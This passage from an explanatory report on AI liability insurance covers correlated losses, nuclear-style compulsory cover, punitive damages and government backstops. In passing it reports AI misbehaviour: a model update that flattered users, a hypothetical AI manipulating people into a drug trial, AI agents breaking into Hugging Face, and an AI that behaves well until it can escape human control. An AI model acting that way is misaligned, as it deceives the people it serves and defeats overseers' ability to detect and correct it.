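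AI insurers also start without an agreed equivalent of multi-factor authentication, a control simple enough for every insurer to require. The nearest candidate that Trout and colleagues name is *least privilege*, giving an agent only the tools and data that its task needs. For example, a refund agent limited to $100 per payment cannot lose $10,000 in a single mistake. An underwriter could check that limit in the agent's settings without understanding how the model works.

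## Catastrophic and correlated losses: where discounts stop working

An insurer can charge a company less for limiting its AI refund agent to $100 per payment, because the limit makes the agent safer. But the limit does nothing about a fault in the underlying model, which could make thousands of other companies' agents fail in the same week. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of business use, according to market figures that Trout and colleagues cite. A premium discount gives a company little reason to take more care when losses are linked like this, or are so large that nobody could pay for them.

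### Why linked losses cost so much more to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of claiming the full amount in any year. The expected annual loss is $10,000 per company, whether or not the claims are linked.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of making a $1 million claim. If the companies fail independently, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year and will see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. It can safely promise to pay if it has $20 million available. Now suppose that all 1,000 companies rely on one model, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. The insurer then has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other, so it needs $1 billion. It cannot ignore the bad year, because European rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough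 capital to survive a once-in-200-year loss.

Premiums supply the first $10 million in each case, and investors have to supply the rest. The table assumes they want 10 per cent a year for putting their money at risk.

| | Independent claims | Linked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per company | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay in a year | $20 million | $1 billion |
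| Money needed from investors | $10 million | $990 million |
| Cost of that money per company | $1,000 | $99,000 |
| Price per company, before expenses | $11,000 | $109,000 |

Selling more policies lowers the charge for investors' money only if the claims are independent. With 10,000 customers and independent claims, the charge falls to about $300 each. If the claims are linked, the insurer needs $10 billion and the charge stays at $99,000 each.

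Real AI risks combine companies' own mistakes with failures of the model they share. Suppose that each accounts for half of a company's expected loss. The insurer still has to be able to pay 1,000 claims at once, so the price stays near $109,000. A company that halves its own mistakes lowers its expected loss by $2,500, so its discount is about 2 per cent.

If the insurer excludes faults in the shared model, the price falls to about $5,800 and the same improvement is worth a discount of at least 43 per cent. The exclusion that Trout and colleagues recommend therefore makes safety discounts work better for the remaining risks. But each company then has to bear any losses from those faults itself, and the model supplier's standard terms usually limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees.

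### Where linked losses could come from

A model supplier can cause correlated failures without any attack. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew it a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A similar change to a model that businesses build on would alter all their chatbots at once.

Trout and colleagues describe other causes of correlated losses. Three cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of the computing that agents run on. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Agents from different companies may also trigger reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people in the world study this last problem full-time.

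None of these causes has yet produced a major loss. Many developers keep a second supplier's model ready in case the first fails, and suppliers usually repair flaws quickly.

Cyber insurers have already survived some correlated losses. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but their loss ratio on US cyber policies that year was only 32.4 per cent, as Trout reports. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion in 2024, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Exclusions and low limits helped reduce both losses, so these cases show that insurers can survive a shared failure when they cover only part of it.

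Exclusions can also fail in court. Many insurers believed they had excluded pandemics from policies covering lost business, until judges ruled against them during COVID-19. An insurer that excludes faults in the underlying model may likewise not find out whether the exclusion is enforceable until thousands of customers have claimed.

### Losses too large for anyone to pay

Specialist AI insurers quoted in a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times, estimate that the biggest AI developers face possible liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re's AI policy pays up to $50 million, which is 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion claim. The insurers quoted sell AI cover, so they benefit from alarming figures, but even if the true exposure were only $1 billion, the policy would pay at most 5 per cent of it.

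A developer can combine cover from several insurers, but not enough to close the gap. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Trout estimates that even in established markets one company can get at most about $20 billion of cover. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude some of the most likely causes of a catastrophe, including war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure.

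A company is *judgment-proof* when it owns too little to pay what a court could order. Trout checked which developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money just after a disaster. Their finances change quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly $47 billion by June 2026, compared with about $2 billion in Trout's figures.

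Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem. That holds for a $20 billion claim, but some experts fear much larger harm. COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States alone, and many experts worry that AI could help someone deliberately start a pandemic.

Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion between them, and the developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The table compares two safeguards.

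| What the safeguard does | Expected harm prevented each year | Saved by the developer and its insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the disaster | $500 million | $10 million |
| Limits the damage to $100 billion | $900 million | $0 |

The second safeguard prevents more harm than the first but saves the developer nothing, because the developer goes bankrupt either way. The first saves the developer a fiftieth of the safeguard's value. Most of that saving would not appear in the premium, because with a $50 million limit the insurer's expected claims fall by only $25,000 a year.

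Investors outside the insurance industry could take on some of this risk through *catastrophe bonds*. Buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. They have to put up the full sum in advance, which makes the cover expensive. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. The researchers think private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions, with some strain, and that governments would have to pay for most of anything larger.

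### How the United States insures nuclear power

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without insurance against a catastrophic accident. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and remove the fear of unlimited claims that kept private companies away.

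The Act makes cover compulsory and arranges it in layers. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm to the public:

1. The plant's own liability insurance pays the first $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies, is the only seller of this cover.
2. The owners of all 95 participating reactors share the other $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. An owner of four reactors would pay $400 million even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant.

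The second layer provides up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that the two layers together provide up to $15.5 billion. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives a total of more than $16 billion, because a court can add a surcharge of up to 5 per cent. The plant owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

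The Act also directs claims to the plant's operator and shields its suppliers. The suppliers therefore don't need their own insurance against the same accident, and insurers can concentrate their money in one policy.

The system paid claims after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave, insurers had money available for families, and they advanced their living costs. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, half of the $140 million then available from the first layer. The NRC later required each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to pay for cleanup after an accident.

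### Whether insurance made the plants safer

Trout and colleagues cite nuclear premium differences of up to about 40 per cent, which insurers base on engineers' safety reports. But the average liability premium was only about $1.5 million per site in 2025, so a 40 per cent difference would be worth about $600,000 a year. An owner who could lose a plant and face a billion-dollar clean-up already has a much stronger reason to avoid accidents.

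There is better evidence that the insurers can recognise a safe plant. Trout reports that their engineers' ratings broadly match the NRC's assessments and a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The insurers also estimated the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that is the difference between one accident every four years and one every 200. When the NRC reviewed actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure proved closer.

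No US commercial reactor has had an accident that damaged its core since Three Mile Island, so the plants have probably become safer. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the electricity companies, may have contributed by requiring its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites researchers who found the institute very effective.

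This influence came from inspection, pressure by other owners and the threat of government action, and did not depend on a discount. Nobody can separate the insurers' effect from that of the regulators, who were tightening their rules in the same years. Every plant had to be insured, so there is no uninsured group for comparison.

In the system's early decades, the government charged each nuclear plant a fee and promised in return to pay for harm above the insured amount. The fee was based on the plant's maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that an owner could therefore lower the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully.

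*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civil nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Engineers know which parts of a reactor must not fail, while an AI developer may not know what its model is capable of. A model can also act in thousands of places at once, whereas a reactor operates at one site.

### Compulsory cover through a mutual

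Trout proposes adapting the nuclear system to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. Each would have to carry at least about $2 billion of liability cover for specified catastrophes, including biological weapons attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. The policy could not exclude any of these catastrophes, and the insurer would need a high financial rating.

Trout would also forbid developers to use a *captive*, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive would satisfy the law without bringing in anyone who would question its owner's decisions.

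Ordinary insurers would probably not sell this cover. The insurers Trout consulted might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, while a nuclear plant pays about 0.3 per cent. Trout expects almost no supply beyond $500 million. Under the proposal, the government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers refused. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, return any surplus to the members and pay for safety research that no member would fund alone. AIUC, Trout's employer, might gain from more demand for standards and testing, but it would not provide the insurance itself.

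Trout thinks a cheaper law requiring many companies to carry $100 million of cover each would achieve much less, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and spread their attention over thousands of small customers.

The small number of members is a serious weakness. Nuclear power divides a $15 billion bill among 95 reactors, but five AI developers would each owe $3 billion. A fault common to all their models could cause losses for every member at once. Unlike electricity companies in different regions, the developers also compete for customers, and they may not want a rival's engineers inspecting their unreleased models. A $2 billion policy would cover only 2 per cent of a $100 billion disaster, so the main argument for it is the inspections that come with it.

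Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can reward safer companies, and their doubt applies here too, though Trout thinks that even a premium based on size could slow a developer that is expanding too fast. Another objection is that insurers would lobby to weaken liability law. Trout cites a study of US legal reforms that found surprisingly little evidence of this, and hopes that private inspection will support public regulation instead of replacing it.

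The proposals also differ on whether to cap liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that a cap makes sense only if the law mainly aims to compensate victims, because a cap removes a company's reason to prevent harm above it. Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays. A cap set well above the company's own resources, with compulsory insurance up to that level, would make the company pay for more harm than it does now. Trout also claims that a cap much above $200 billion would not make companies more careful, but this is a guess.

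### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants developers to pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would make the developer compensate the victims and pay *punitive damages*, an additional sum proportional to the catastrophe the developer had risked.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part, some of whom suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and punitive damages would reflect the danger that a system that deceives people might do far greater harm elsewhere. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face might be another candidate for punitive damages.

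The method depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. With 1,000, a court could in principle charge for a $1 trillion catastrophe by adding $1 billion to the damages in each case. With only ten, it would have to add $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil accepts this, and would consider requiring government approval of new models if near misses turned out to be rare.

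Near misses could be rarest for the most dangerous systems. Weil points out that an AI system aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Its developer would face no punitive damages beforehand. The prospect of these damages also gives developers a reason to hide near misses, or to train away the minor failures that reveal a problem without fixing the problem itself.

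Trout raises four other objections. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts may struggle to find smaller harms that reliably indicate larger ones. Judges and juries would estimate the risk inconsistently. And developers who don't know how much they would have to pay might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety work. Trout prefers a fee that developers know in advance.

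### A government backstop

Governments usually end up paying for the worst disasters, whatever they have promised. A government backstop makes this explicit and sets in advance how much private insurers pay first. Some in the AI industry have asked the US government for one.

Terrorism insurance is the usual precedent. Before 2001, US insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, much as many of them now silently cover AI. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans, which grounded aircraft and stopped building projects. A federal programme then promised to share future losses, and insurers began covering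 terrorism again.

The programme revived the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. They contrast it with the nuclear system, which has made the government a small profit.

How much a government backstop weakens a developer's incentive to take care depends on where the backstop starts and who still has to pay. In the earlier example, the developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion, and halving the chance of the disaster saved them $10 million a year. If the government covered only victims' losses above $20 billion, that saving would not change, because the developer and its insurers could not have paid those losses anyway. If the government took over all liability above $2 billion, the saving would fall to $1 million a year. Even a backstop that left the saving unchanged might encourage developers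 to release riskier models, because investors and customers would worry less about a disaster.

Trout proposes charging developers for the government's promise, with a fee for each large training run that rises with the estimated risk. To estimate the risk, the government would survey independent experts and the developers every year. Each respondent would give an estimate and predict the others' answers, and would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. A developer has a reason to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore its answers when setting its fee.

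Nobody has tried this method on AI catastrophes, and Trout accepts that it needs more testing. Trout also suggests basing the fee on the amount of computing used in training, much as the nuclear fee is based on power output. Unless the rates also differ between developers, one that trains its model carefully will pay the same as one that does not.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether taxpayers should cover the risks of a private technology at all. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines partly because vaccination protects everyone, and the public benefit of an AI product is often less clear. No government could compensate anyone after human extinction, so for that risk the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous activity.

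### Direct regulation

A government can also forbid a developer to train or release a model until it meets certain conditions. This works even if the developer could never pay for the harm, because the rule applies before any harm occurs. Nuclear plants have always needed a government licence as well as insurance.

Weil doubts that regulators can write adequate rules for AI. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to reliably make very capable AI systems follow human intentions. Weil thinks that no rule short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability could ensure safety, and that strict rules together with limited liability almost entirely stopped the growth of nuclear power. The argument also counts against insurance, because insurers cannot price safeguards without knowing which ones work.

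Trout notes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, which is a problem for both regulators and insurers. Governments, however, can use classified information to test whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from those tests. A regulator could use the same scores to decide whether a developer may release the model.
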